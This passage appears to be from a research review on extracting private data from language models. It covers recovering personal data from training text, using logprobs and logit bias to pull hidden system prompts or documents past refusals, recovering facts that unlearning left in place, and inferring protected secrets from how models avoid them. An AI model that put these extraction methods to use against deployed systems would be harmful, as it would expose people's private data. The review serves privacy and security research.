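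A model can produce a correct email address without having remembered it. Many organisations build addresses from first and last names, so anyone who knows the name and the domain can try the usual patterns. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) measured how often such guesses are right in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* They collected 3,238 pairs of names and addresses from the Enron emails, leaving out Enron's own addresses because their pattern was too obvious. They compared GPT-Neo, a family of small open models trained on these emails, with a simple rule that used no language model.

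Given the domain but no example addresses, the rule was right 15.8% of the time and the best GPT-Neo model 16.6%. With one to five example addresses from the same domain, the rule reached 43% to 47%, while the best model reached 37%. Nearly all the addresses the models got right followed a standard pattern. Huang and colleagues also found some memorization. When they gave the largest model the 200 tokens that preceded an address in the training data, it recovered 8.8% of the addresses, including 42 that followed no standard pattern.

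The two studies used different people and models, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But a rule can evidently reach 36% without any memorized data, and one that tries several patterns per person would do better. Zhou and colleagues didn't test such a rule, so their result may mainly show that GPT-3.5 guesses addresses in its lower-ranked answers when its top answer is a refusal.

Phone numbers are better evidence of memorization, because the digits can't be guessed from a person's name. GPT-3.5's rate for phone numbers rose from 0% to 1.1%, or 2.2% with the domain, which is a handful of people at most.

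A model that outputs a correct phone number may have worked it out from clues in the prompt. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three multilingual models in 32 languages and measured how much of each answer already appeared in the prompt. They divided the length of the longest matching string by the length of the answer, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means the prompt contained the whole answer. When the largest model was given the text preceding a phone number, the average overlap was 0.85 for the numbers it recovered and 0.18 for those it missed. Many of the prompts contained a fax number or a neighbouring extension that differed from the answer by only one or two digits.

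When Luo and colleagues excluded prompts with an overlap above 0.5, recovery of phone numbers and email addresses fell to almost zero. The same kind of clue could have inflated the Enron results, since the 150 tokens before a phone number often belong to an email signature. However, Luo and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion parameters and looked only at greedy answers when trying to complete the training text. Their work weakens the usual interpretation of a hit, but it doesn't measure what lower-ranked tokens might add.

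None of these doubts apply to the planted data. The researchers invented it, so the models could only have got it from the prompt.

### How far the results reach

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the attack. The tested models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest with a known size has 13 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues tested no documents longer than 500 tokens, while real applications may retrieve many pages at a time. They acknowledge that the attack takes a lot of computation. Their setup simply joined the documents and the user's message, and they also acknowledge that some applications may not do this.

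The attack also requires more than access to logprobs. The attacker must find the candidate tokens, make the model continue from a chosen one, and read the scores of the resulting text for the detector. If an interface returns logprobs but offers no control over the output, the attacker cannot choose the token and would have to repeat the request until sampling picked the right one, about 50 times for "Maria".

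Logit bias provides the missing control, because banning the top token makes the model continue from the next one. The paper describes the added overhead as negligible. But logit bias alone doesn't supply the scores that the detector uses, and measuring them by bisection would take many requests for each token of the answer. An attacker could judge the text by eye instead, though less accurately. The attack is therefore most practical where an interface offers both logit bias and these scores.

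Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *The Model's Tell*, while building a detector for defenders. They tested eleven open-weight models, the largest of which, Kimi-K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. They gave each model a hidden system prompt or a set of retrieved documents, followed by either an ordinary question or an attempt to extract the hidden text. Before the model wrote anything, they measured the probabilities it would give to the first 20 tokens of the hidden text. A small classifier then used these 20 probabilities to tell the attacks from the ordinary questions.

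They scored the classifier by how often it rated a random attack as riskier than a random ordinary question, where guessing gives 50%. When both the hidden texts and the attacks were new to the classifier, it scored between 81% and 98%, depending on the model and the kind of text. For Kimi-K3, it scored 94% on system prompts and 93% on documents. The probabilities of a fixed sentence announcing a disclosure worked even better, scoring 94% or more for every model.

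In much larger and newer models, a request for hidden text still changes the token probabilities before the answer begins. This doesn't show that an attacker could recover the text when the model refuses, because the classifier only distinguishes attacks from ordinary questions, whether or not the model would have refused, and the defender measures the probabilities of text it already knows.

Attackers may not always need the lower-ranked tokens. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that several newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, often copied retrieved documents into their visible answers.

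## Memorised and supposedly deleted training text

A model can leak text from its training data as well as from documents in its context. Developers usually test for this by giving the model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether greedy decoding produces the rest word for word. They often also use greedy decoding to check unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Because greedy decoding picks only the top-ranked token at each step, a memorised passage can seem unmemorised if just one of its tokens ranks second, and a fact can seem deleted when it has only dropped a few places in the ranking.

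### One wrong token in a memorised passage

Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, measure such near misses with what they call k/n-correction. They split a training passage into a prefix, which the attacker has, and a suffix of n tokens, which the attacker wants. At each position in the suffix, they give the model the true text up to that point and check whether the true next token ranks first. The number of positions where it doesn't is k:

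k = Σₜ 1[ argmaxᵥ p(v | prefix, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≠ sₜ ]

Here sₜ is the true token at position t, and the bracket equals 1 if the top-ranked token differs from sₜ and 0 otherwise.

Their example is the sentence "Alice's ID is 123 456 789", with each digit as a token. Given "Alice's ID is", the model writes 000 000 000, which gets all nine digits wrong. If the attacker changes the first digit to 1, the model correctly continues with 23 456 but then writes 666. If the attacker changes the first digit of 666 to 7, the model correctly finishes with 89. k is therefore only 2, because only the 1 and the 7 were not the model's top choice.

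An older measure is how much of the passage the model must be given before greedy decoding completes the rest. Here it must be given everything up to and including the 7, so "Alice's ID is 1" counts as a safe prefix, even though an attacker who corrects just the next digit gets the whole number.

Chen and Shokri applied their measure to Pythia 6.9B, an open model with public training data. They took 1,000 passages from each of seven sources, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code, and used the last ten tokens of each passage as the suffix.

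| Tokens not ranked first (k out of 10) | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% |
| 1 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 44.7% |
| 6 to 10 | 26.1% |

They describe every passage with k above zero, 89.5% of the total, as partially memorised. This is a loose use of the term, because a model can rank many tokens of an ordinary sentence first without having seen it. When k is 8, the model has got two tokens out of ten right, which it can do without any memory of the passage. The 19% of passages with a k of 1 or 2 are better candidates for memorisation, although some may also just be predictable. Code, which follows strict patterns, was the easiest source to complete, with k at zero for more than 40% of passages. The average k fell as the models grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, which could mean that larger models memorise more, predict better, or both.

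When the true token did not rank first, it was usually not far below. Depending on the source, it ranked second in 22 to 37% of these cases, in the top four in 41 to 56%, in the top eight in 56 to 69%, and in the top 20 in 72 to 82%. An interface that returns 20 logprobs would therefore usually include the true token, but the attacker would still have to work out which of the 20 it was.

### Comparing two models to find the trained token

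To pick it out, Chen and Shokri use a second model, called the reference model, which has memorised less. A common word is likely to follow the prefix in both models. A memorised token should be much more likely in the model that memorised the passage. Their method, membership decoding, scores each of the top 20 tokens at every step and picks the highest score. With their default setting, the formula simplifies to

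score = 4p / (3r + 1)

where p is the token's probability in the target model and r is its probability in the reference model.

Suppose that, after "123 456", the target model gives "6" a probability of 0.50 and "7" a probability of 0.40, while the reference model gives them 0.30 and 0.10. The score is 1.05 for "6" and 1.23 for "7", so the method picks "7", the correct digit, while greedy decoding picks "6".

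The simpler ratio p/r works badly because it favours tokens that are rare in both models. A token with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 would get a ratio of 100 and rank above both digits. In the experiments, this ratio recovered almost nothing, not even passages that greedy decoding completes on its own. Adding 1 to the denominator prevents this but also limits what the method can correct. The denominator always lies between 1 and 4, so a token with less than a quarter of the top token's probability can never win. In the medical example, the method could not rank "Maria", at 0.02, above "Sorry", at 0.90.

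The reference model was Pythia 70M, about a hundredth the size of the target model. The table shows how often membership decoding recovered all ten tokens.

| k | Greedy decoding | Membership decoding, average of seven sources | Membership decoding, code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 87.1% | 94.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 9.1% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The zeros for greedy decoding follow from the definition of k. Across five model sizes, the average success rate was 5 to 9% for k = 1 and below 1% for k = 2, with no reported successes for larger k. Longer suffixes were only slightly harder to recover. On Pythia 2.8B, the method recovered 6.6% of ten-token suffixes with one missing token and 6.0% of 50-token suffixes.

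The top row matters as much as the other two because an attacker doesn't know k in advance. The method therefore rescores every token and sometimes replaces a correct one, which spoiled about one in eight of the passages that greedy decoding completes. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the method loses at least as many passages as it gains. An attacker could also run greedy decoding, but would then need a way to choose between the two answers.

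A reference model can be more useful for choosing between complete answers. In *R.R*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small open models by training them further on texts containing personal data. They then tried to recover names and other details that had been masked in copies of those texts. They sampled candidates from the fine-tuned model and ranked them with a score that also included how well each one fitted according to the original model. On Enron emails, the top-ranked candidate was correct 17 to 33% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 6 to 19% for the best earlier method.

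This attack must produce a single answer, which the phone-number experiments of Zhou and colleagues may not have required. The text after each mask makes the attack easier, as does fine-tuning on a fairly small collection, which probably leaves stronger traces than the original training on a huge one.

### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker without logprobs can simply sample many times. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n samples have a probability of at least p of containing it at least once. If a single sample reproduces the passage with probability q, the probability that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

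1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

and reaching a probability of p takes

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

If a passage leaks in 1% of samples, the chance that it appears at least once is 10% in 10 samples, 50% in 69, 87% in 200 and 99% in 459.

A developer auditing a model can calculate q without drawing these samples. One pass through the model gives the probability of each true token in the passage, and q is the product of these probabilities. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the formula. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that fill in text over several steps rather than from left to right. For these models, q is the product of each true token's probability at the step where the model fills it in.

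In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, a single token made a greedy decoding test miss a memorised passage. They gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training passage and looked for the next 50. The model ranked 49 of those tokens first, but ranked the 37th token second. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong 37th token and never returned to the passage. Sampling from the top 40 tokens at each step reproduced all 50 tokens with a probability of 16.2%. In Chen and Shokri's terms, this is a passage with k = 1 and n = 50.

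They then measured 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, again with 50 tokens given and 50 to recover:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Top-40 sampling, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.0% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.1% | 16.1% |

The maximum applies to an attacker with an enormous number of attempts. Top-40 sampling can't produce a passage if any of its tokens ranks below 40th, so even unlimited attempts would not recover everything.

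Greedy decoding can overstate the risk from someone who tries only a few times. If a passage counts as extractable once it has a 50% chance of appearing, sampling from Pythia 2.8B needed about 17 attempts per passage to match the greedy rate. It needed about 170 if the required chance was 99.9%.

The choice of test can also change which model looks safer. Greedy decoding recovered more training text from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size with the same training data. Repeated sampling recovered more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts.

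With enough samples, a model could produce a passage by luck, so Hayes and colleagues repeated the test on 10,000 emails from a spam collection that Pythia had not seen. Of these, 0.3% had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 samples, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails in the training data. Luck therefore probably explains few of the Enron results, although the spam emails came from a different source and may have been harder to predict.

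Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Llama and OPT, another family of open models. Most sampling methods leaked more passages than greedy decoding after 3 to 20 attempts per passage. After 30 attempts, the best method had leaked up to 2.14 times as many as greedy decoding. They counted a passage as leaked after n attempts if q, the chance of producing it in one attempt, was above 1/n. A passage that meets this threshold has at least a 63% chance of appearing at least once in n attempts.

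They also tested whether a model is more likely to produce a slightly wrong copy than an exact one. When the model sampled from its top five tokens, 85 to 95% of four-token names were no more likely to appear with one or two errors than with none. A wrong token tends to lead the model away from the memorised text. But when the model sampled from its whole vocabulary, at least 36% of names in one dataset and 52% in the other were more likely to appear with one error than with none.

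Tiwari and Suh argue for measuring each passage separately, because an average can hide very different risks. Suppose a model has memorised 100 records, and a sample leaks the requested record 1% of the time on average. If every record has the same 1% risk, an attacker who takes 200 samples for each will see about 87 records. If one record always leaks and the others never do, the attacker will see only that one, however many samples they take.

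### A different use of "low-probability tokens"

Research on membership inference also uses low-probability tokens, but in a different sense. A membership test tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. The attacker already has the text, and the low-probability tokens are the tokens in that text that the model rates as unlikely, rather than alternatives that the model didn't output.

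A well-known test of this kind, Min-K%, averages the logprobs of the least likely k% of tokens in the text. Most texts that a model wasn't trained on contain a few words to which it assigns very low probability. If the model assigns a fairly high probability even to "barometers" in the record "Maria collects antique barometers", it may have been trained on that record.

*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) adds a reference model to this idea. Its test, HT-MIA, takes the tokens in a text to which a fine-tuned model assigns the lowest probabilities, and measures what share of them are more probable under that model than under the original one. The higher the share, the more likely the text was part of the fine-tuning data.

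They scored the test by how often it ranked a random training text above a random other text, where guessing gives 50%. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B after fine-tuning on two collections of clinical notes:

| Test | Synthetic notes (Asclepius) | Augmented Clinical Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K% | 61% | 80% |
| Comparison of the two models over the whole text | 67% | 86% |
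| HT-MIA | 73% | 87% |

HT-MIA identified 8% of the training notes in the first collection and 43% in the second when the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of the other notes. On film reviews, the comparison over the whole text did better than HT-MIA. HT-MIA also often did worse than two newer tests, EZ-MIA and WBC, especially when false alarms had to be rare.

The attacker needs an interface that scores text they supply, not just one that lists alternatives for text the model writes. They also need a reference model that splits text into the same tokens as the target model. In further tests on a Qwen model, HT-MIA did no better than guessing when the model was trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single text can change the model. The settings in those tests gave only a weak formal guarantee.

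### How a deleted fact can pass a greedy test

Developers use unlearning to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material, because retraining a large model without that material would cost too much. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the loss on the material.

Gradient ascent lowers the correct token's logit with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so unlike refusal training, it pushes harder as the token becomes less likely. If it runs too long, it damages the rest of the model, so developers stop it early or combine it with training on material the model should keep. Another common method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats the unwanted answers as bad examples and is designed to keep the model close to its original state. Neither method controls how far down the ranking the correct answer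 ends up.

Suppose unlearning reduces the probability of a correct answer from 90% to 1%, just below two wrong ones. Greedy decoding then gives a wrong answer every time, so the fact looks deleted. But 200 samples have an 87% chance of including the correct answer. If its first token ranks third, a single request for logprobs will also show that token.

In 2023, Patil, Hase and Bansal proposed in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* that a deletion should count as a failure if the correct answer appears anywhere in an attacker's limited set of candidate answers. This standard suits secrets that an attacker can check, such as passwords.

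In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2025) evaluate the whole distribution of answers. They sampled many answers to each question and estimated the average leak, how much it varied, and statistical bounds on it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) object in *Leak@k* that an average over single answers doesn't show what a user can obtain by asking repeatedly.

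### Measuring the worst of many answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues instead measure the worst leak among k answers. They score each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the forbidden information it contains, and define

leak@k = E[ max(S₁, …, Sₖ) ]

where S₁ to Sₖ are the scores of k independent answers and E is the average over repeated draws. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, and a question leaks with probability q, this equals 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. The researchers sampled 200 answers per question and averaged over all possible selections of k.

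Their clearest results come from TOFU, a benchmark about 200 fictional authors. A small Llama model learned facts about all of them and then had to forget those about 20. The table shows the share of questions about those 20 authors for which at least one of k answers, sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, revealed the fact. The last column shows the average accuracy on questions about authors the model was supposed to remember.

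| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% | 36.9% |
| Control, trained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% | 38.2% |
| GradDiff (gradient ascent plus training on facts to keep) | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% | 36.4% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| NPO+ENT | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% | 37.7% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% | 35.0% |
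| PMC | 1.0% | 4.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% | 39.7% |

Leaks rise with k for every method, but more slowly than they would if all questions were equally exposed. With NPO, a single answer to a question about the 20 authors leaks 20.6% of the time. If every question had that same risk, 84% would leak within eight answers. The actual figure is 47.6%, so some questions must leak easily while others hardly ever do.

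The control model's results weaken Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that current methods provide only an illusion of forgetting. The control was never trained on the 20 authors, yet it answered 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. Many of the facts are easy to guess, such as an author's field or a plausible name. NPO's 74.5% is therefore only about 12 points above what guessing achieves, and its variant BLUR-NPO scores below the control. GradDiff scores 21 points above the control, which is much stronger evidence of leftover knowledge.

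The same problem appears in MUSE-News, a benchmark based on BBC articles. One question asks which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. Under greedy decoding, three unlearned models wrote unrelated text. In 64 samples, all three produced 669, but so did a control model that had not trained on the article. Across the benchmark, NPO's score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 0.23 with one answer to 0.94 with 128.

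Guessing is an even bigger problem in WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. With four options, eight random guesses have a 90% chance of including the correct answer. The researchers therefore also asked the biology questions without options and had another model judge the answers. The model treated with RMU, which disrupts the internal representation of the unwanted material, still leaked more as they drew more samples. The model treated with NPO leaked nothing because it produced gibberish.

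Top-p had more effect on the TOFU results than temperature did. With p at 0.2, leaks barely increased with k, even at a temperature of 1. Sampling with such a low threshold is almost the same as greedy decoding, which hides leftover knowledge without removing it.

### Training against sampled leaks

Several methods are meant to fix the problem during training. Some change the entropy of the model's answers, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely and low when one token is much more likely than the rest.

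Scholten and colleagues proposed NPO+ENT, which lowers the entropy so that sampled answers stay closer to the greedy one. On TOFU, it leaked slightly more than plain NPO, both with one answer and with 128. Even if it worked better, it would offer little protection against a user who can see logprobs, because the lower-ranked tokens could keep their order.

Other methods reduce leaks by using the model's own sampled answers in training. PMC samples several answers and trains the model on those a separate preference model rates best. It reduced leaks on TOFU to 14.9% with 128 answers, but accuracy on the facts the model was meant to keep fell by about a third. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples answers to the forbidden questions, finds those that leak, and trains the model to avoid them. The resulting model leaked on only 4.1% of questions and kept slightly more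 of the other knowledge than the original model.

This is the best result in the table, but it has two weaknesses. On TOFU, RULE trains on the same questions that the test uses, so it may work less well when a user words them differently. It also leaks far less than the control, which suggests that the model has learned to avoid the correct answers, since a model that had forgotten them would sometimes guess right. If a question has only a few plausible answers, someone could identify the correct one because it never appears, as with the secret word "bracket" in GPT-5.4's stories.

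RULE worked less well on the news articles. It reduced the score for 128 answers from 0.97 before unlearning to 0.68, and the score on knowledge the model was meant to keep fell from 0.32 to 0.20.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six other methods on larger models. They took questions that each model no longer answered correctly after unlearning, and measured how many it answered correctly when they sampled instead of using greedy decoding. These are the results for direct questions:

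| Unlearning method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.4% | 18.0% | 82.6% |
| NPO | 49.2% | 29.8% | 39.0% |
| Task vector | 32.6% | 15.9% | 32.5% |
| RMU | 73.5% | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| Attention shifting | 78.1% | 96.0% | 90.8% |
| PALU | 4.0% | 51.8% | 30.3% |

The task vector method finds the change in weights that extra training on the unwanted text would cause and subtracts it from the model. Attention shifting makes the model pay less attention to important words in that text. PALU raises the entropy at the start of an answer, so that the correct token no longer stands out among the leading candidates. This is the opposite of what NPO+ENT does, and it should also make a list of logprobs less informative.

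With PALU, sampling recovered only 4% of the answers from Llama, but the model's score on a reasoning benchmark halved. The protection was much weaker on both Qwen models. No method kept recovery low on all three models. The largest of them has 32 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to the biggest current models.

Some of the recovered answers may again be guesses, because the benchmark has no control model that never learned the facts. It also doesn't include RULE, PMC or NPO+ENT, so the evidence that training against sampled leaks works comes mainly from RULE's developers.

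Qian and colleagues also recovered answers without looking at lower-ranked tokens, by storing the weights with fewer bits. Models that had unlearned through gradient ascent or NPO then correctly answered 78 to 87% of the direct questions they had failed after unlearning. The facts behind those answers were still in the models, and unlearning had done little more than lower their rank. Unlearning may change many weights so little that rounding them undoes the change.

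Changing the question can have a similar effect. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, recovered an average of 15 to 34% of supposedly deleted answers by sampling, depending on the benchmark. Drawing the model's attention to important words in the question recovered 31 to 54% with greedy decoding, though this method also had more than one chance to succeed, because the researchers tried several sets of words for each question. Still, an answer that ranks low for one wording can rank first for another, so a test that samples many answers to a single wording can miss it.

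## Secrets that can be read from ordinary text without any probabilities

A model trained to avoid a forbidden answer can reveal it by never producing it. A system prompt that tells a model to protect a value can have the same effect. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (August 2026, revised November), Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues recovered secret two-digit numbers perfectly from two leading commercial models, using only the text of their answers to ordinary requests. They suggest that models avoid the number they have to protect, leaving a detectable gap in their output. Experiments with secret words in stories show that a model's writing can also drift towards the secret, and that an instruction to keep the secret can reverse the direction.

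### The number that never appears

Suppose a system prompt contains the secret number 47 and forbids the model to output it. A user keeps asking for random numbers from 00 to 99. In the ideal case, the model picks each of the other 99 numbers equally often and never picks 47, so eventually 47 is the only number missing.

Once i different numbers have appeared, the next draw is a new one with probability (99 − i)/99, so the average wait for a new number is 99/(99 − i) draws. Adding up the waits for all 99 numbers gives

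99 × (1/99 + 1/98 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 99 × 5.18 ≈ 513

The last wrong number alone takes 99 draws on average to appear. Most wrong numbers appear much earlier, leaving about 37 candidates after 100 draws, 14 after 200 and six after 300. For a four-digit secret, it takes about 98,000 draws on average for every wrong number to appear.

Real models don't choose evenly. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the exact probabilities that 18 families of open models gave each number when asked for a random one. Chat versions chose less evenly than base versions in all 15 families where a comparison was possible. They almost never chose multiples of 10, and when the range was 1 to 100, their most common favourite was 42. So an observer learns very little if 40 is missing from such a model's lists, but has reason to be suspicious if 42 is.

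Models also don't always avoid the secret completely. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its two-digit secret about 0.37% of the time, compared with the 1% expected if it chose uniformly. At that rate, the secret has an 85% chance of appearing at least once in 513 draws, and an observer who rules out every number that appears would then rule out the secret. To read the signal, the observer therefore has to compare the model's behavior statistically with how the same model behaves when it holds other secrets.

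### Eight commercial models

Fairoze and colleagues describe the attack as a game. A challenger puts a secret in a model's context. The attacker sends k requests from a permitted set, reads the answers and guesses whether some yes-or-no statement about the context is true. Having learned from the public version how the model's answers vary with the secret, the attacker chooses the value of b (true or false) that makes the observed answers most likely:

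b′ = argmax_b Π P(rᵢ | pᵢ, b)

Here pᵢ is a request and rᵢ is its answer. Several yes-or-no statements together can identify one of many values, and four are enough for a digit.

In the main experiment, the secret was a random number of one, two, four or eight digits, which the system prompt told the model to keep private. All eight models refused every direct request for it. The researchers then sent 18 kinds of harmless request, including lists of random numbers, recipes and quizzes. They drew 1,000 secrets for each model and length, and collected ten answers to each request for every secret. They trained decoders, small language models that predict the secret's digits, on most of this text and tested them on the rest. Decoders trained on shuffled secrets did no better than chance.

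| Digits in the secret | Blind guess | Best recovery of the whole secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% from six models, 99% from Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% from GPT-5.4 nano |
| 2 | 1% | 100% from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 4 | 0.01% | 82% from Claude Opus 4.6, 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The 82% comes from a method that recovers one digit at a time and restricts each new request to numbers that fit the digits found so far. This leaves fewer candidates at each step, which makes avoidance easier to see. Compared with the simpler method, it raised the recovery rate from 44% to 82% on Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered it from 44% to 23% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

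These are best-case figures, because the researchers report the most successful combination of request, decoder and number of answers for each model. Selecting the best result especially inflates weak scores. With 100 test secrets, the best of a hundred useless decoders would typically get about 18 first digits right instead of ten. This selection can't explain scores of 82% or 100%. In the two-digit test, every test secret had also occurred in the training data, so the decoder only had to recognise a value it had been trained on. This is realistic, because an attacker can try all 100 values in advance. In the four-digit test, only five of the 98 different test secrets had occurred in training.

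The paper describes Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano as resistant because recovery from them never exceeded chance for secrets of four or more digits. This can't be true of every individual digit, since the first digit of eight-digit secrets was recoverable 19% of the time from GPT-5.4 nano and more than 30% of the time from every other model, including Grok 4.1 Fast.

First digits were generally the most exposed. Decoders recovered the first of eight digits every time from Gemini 3.1 Pro, although they averaged only 41% over all eight positions. The model must be changing how often it writes many numbers that begin like the secret, because avoiding only the secret itself would barely affect the first digits. If a model left out one eight-digit number and chose evenly among the rest, the share of numbers starting with the secret's first digit would fall from 10% to 9.999999%, a change too small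 to detect with any realistic number of lists. One plausible reason is that the model writes a number from left to right, so anything that steers it away from the secret has to act on the first token.

### Does avoidance explain the leak?

To measure avoidance, Fairoze and colleagues define a suppression score:

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

P(secret) is how often the secret appears among the numbers of its length that the model writes, and P(uniform) is how often it would appear if all numbers of that length were equally likely, which is 1% for two digits. A score of 1 means the secret never appears, and 0 means it appears at the uniform rate. If a model's lists don't depend on the secret, its average score over many random secrets is close to 0, because numbers it writes too often, such as 42, offset numbers it writes too rarely, such as 40. The score for any single secret can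 be badly misleading because nothing offsets the model's bias for or against that number.

The researchers tested four predictions of their explanation that avoidance causes the leak. One was that a decoder should be able to recover the protected number but not other numbers in the same context. To test this, they added harmless numbers and varied whether the prompt introduced the secret as a secret code or listed it in a file of personal notes. The decoders never recovered the harmless numbers more often than chance. They recovered Gemini 3.1 Pro's two-digit secret 54 to 62% of the time in all four set-ups. When the secret was in a cluttered file, recovery fell from 38% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 49% to 1%, the same as a blind guess, for GPT-5.4.

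These rates are far below the headline 100%, even in the simplest of the four set-ups. The extra numbers may be partly responsible, but this time the researchers also tested the decoders on secret values absent from the training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change matters.

Another prediction is that models with more suppression should leak more. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between suppression and leakage was 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. However, this correlation mostly reflects the gap between models that leak a lot and models that hardly leak. Among the three leakiest models it was 0.50, but three models are too few to support a conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked more than GPT-5.4 despite a slightly lower suppression score (0.63 against 0.69). The eight models also come from only four companies, two from each, so their results are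 not independent.

The researchers then varied the wording of the secrecy instruction and tested decoders trained only on the standard wording. The table shows how often the decoders got each digit of a two-digit secret right. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Long formal policy | Firm rule, secret placed last | Standard wording | One short line | Entry in a notes file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
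| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 47% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 49% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 11% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30% | 14% | 23% | 24% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 71% | 70% | 69% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the most forceful instruction made the secret easiest to read. Under every wording, Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily and its suppression was almost complete.

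The low scores on the right of the table may mean that the output contained less information, or only that decoders trained on the standard wording no longer suited it. The rise under the formal policy is better evidence of a change in information, because unfamiliar wording should make a decoder worse. Each cell is based on only ten secrets, though, so small differences mean little, including scores slightly below 10%.

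The last prediction is about how training affects the leak. OLMo-3-32B-Think is an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of its training. A two-digit secret has 6.64 bits of uncertainty. After decoding, 2.91 bits remained for the base model and 1.37 bits for the model from the final stage. The two stages that mattered were training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This fits the idea that better obedience brings more avoidance. But the base model, which had none of this training, already leaked more than half of the information, so learned obedience can't explain the whole leak.

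A further experiment suggests that secrets also leak in other ways. The researchers sent six of the models 178 requests from real chat users while the context held a one-digit secret, then deleted every digit from the answers. A decoder that used only the length of the answers identified the secret 41% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 58% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% for guessing. A decoder that used the meaning of the sentences reached 61% for Claude Opus 4.6. Even GPT-5.4 nano leaked a little. Because the answers contained no digits, a missing number can't explain these results. They seem inconsistent with the main experiment, where open-ended writing revealed nothing detectable about two-digit secrets, although ten possible values are much easier to tell apart than a hundred.

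Avoidance is therefore a good explanation for why lists of numbers expose a protected number and why emphasis made the leak worse in some models, but it does not account for all of it.

### Memories that shape an email

Assistants increasingly store facts about their users and put them into the context of later conversations. *CIMemories*, a benchmark of invented users with more than 100 facts each, tests whether models keep such facts out of texts where they don't belong. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of 15 facts about one of these users and had it write routine texts such as emails. A decoder then had to determine from a text whether a particular fact had been in the context.

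In one example, the model wrote an email to a review committee explaining changes in the user's productivity. The email mentioned four days of leave for a court case, which any reader could spot. It did not mention that the user had read two books about adoption, but the decoder correctly inferred that this was also in the context.

Overall, the decoder detected 64% of the facts that were present and wrongly reported 32% of those that were not. For comparison, the researchers asked another language model to look for facts that the text openly revealed. It detected 8%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. When they adjusted the decoder to have the same false-alarm rate, it detected 14%.

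The decoder detected more than the text openly stated, but its result for any one person would be weak evidence. If one user in ten had a certain medical condition on file, only about 18% of the users it flagged would have it. The attacker also needs to know which fact to look for, because the decoder only tests whether a given fact was present. All the results come from a single invented user.

The researchers also extracted complete Social Security numbers from personal agents built on two of the models, but in that case the attacker created the channel instead of reading an existing one.

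### Secret words in stories

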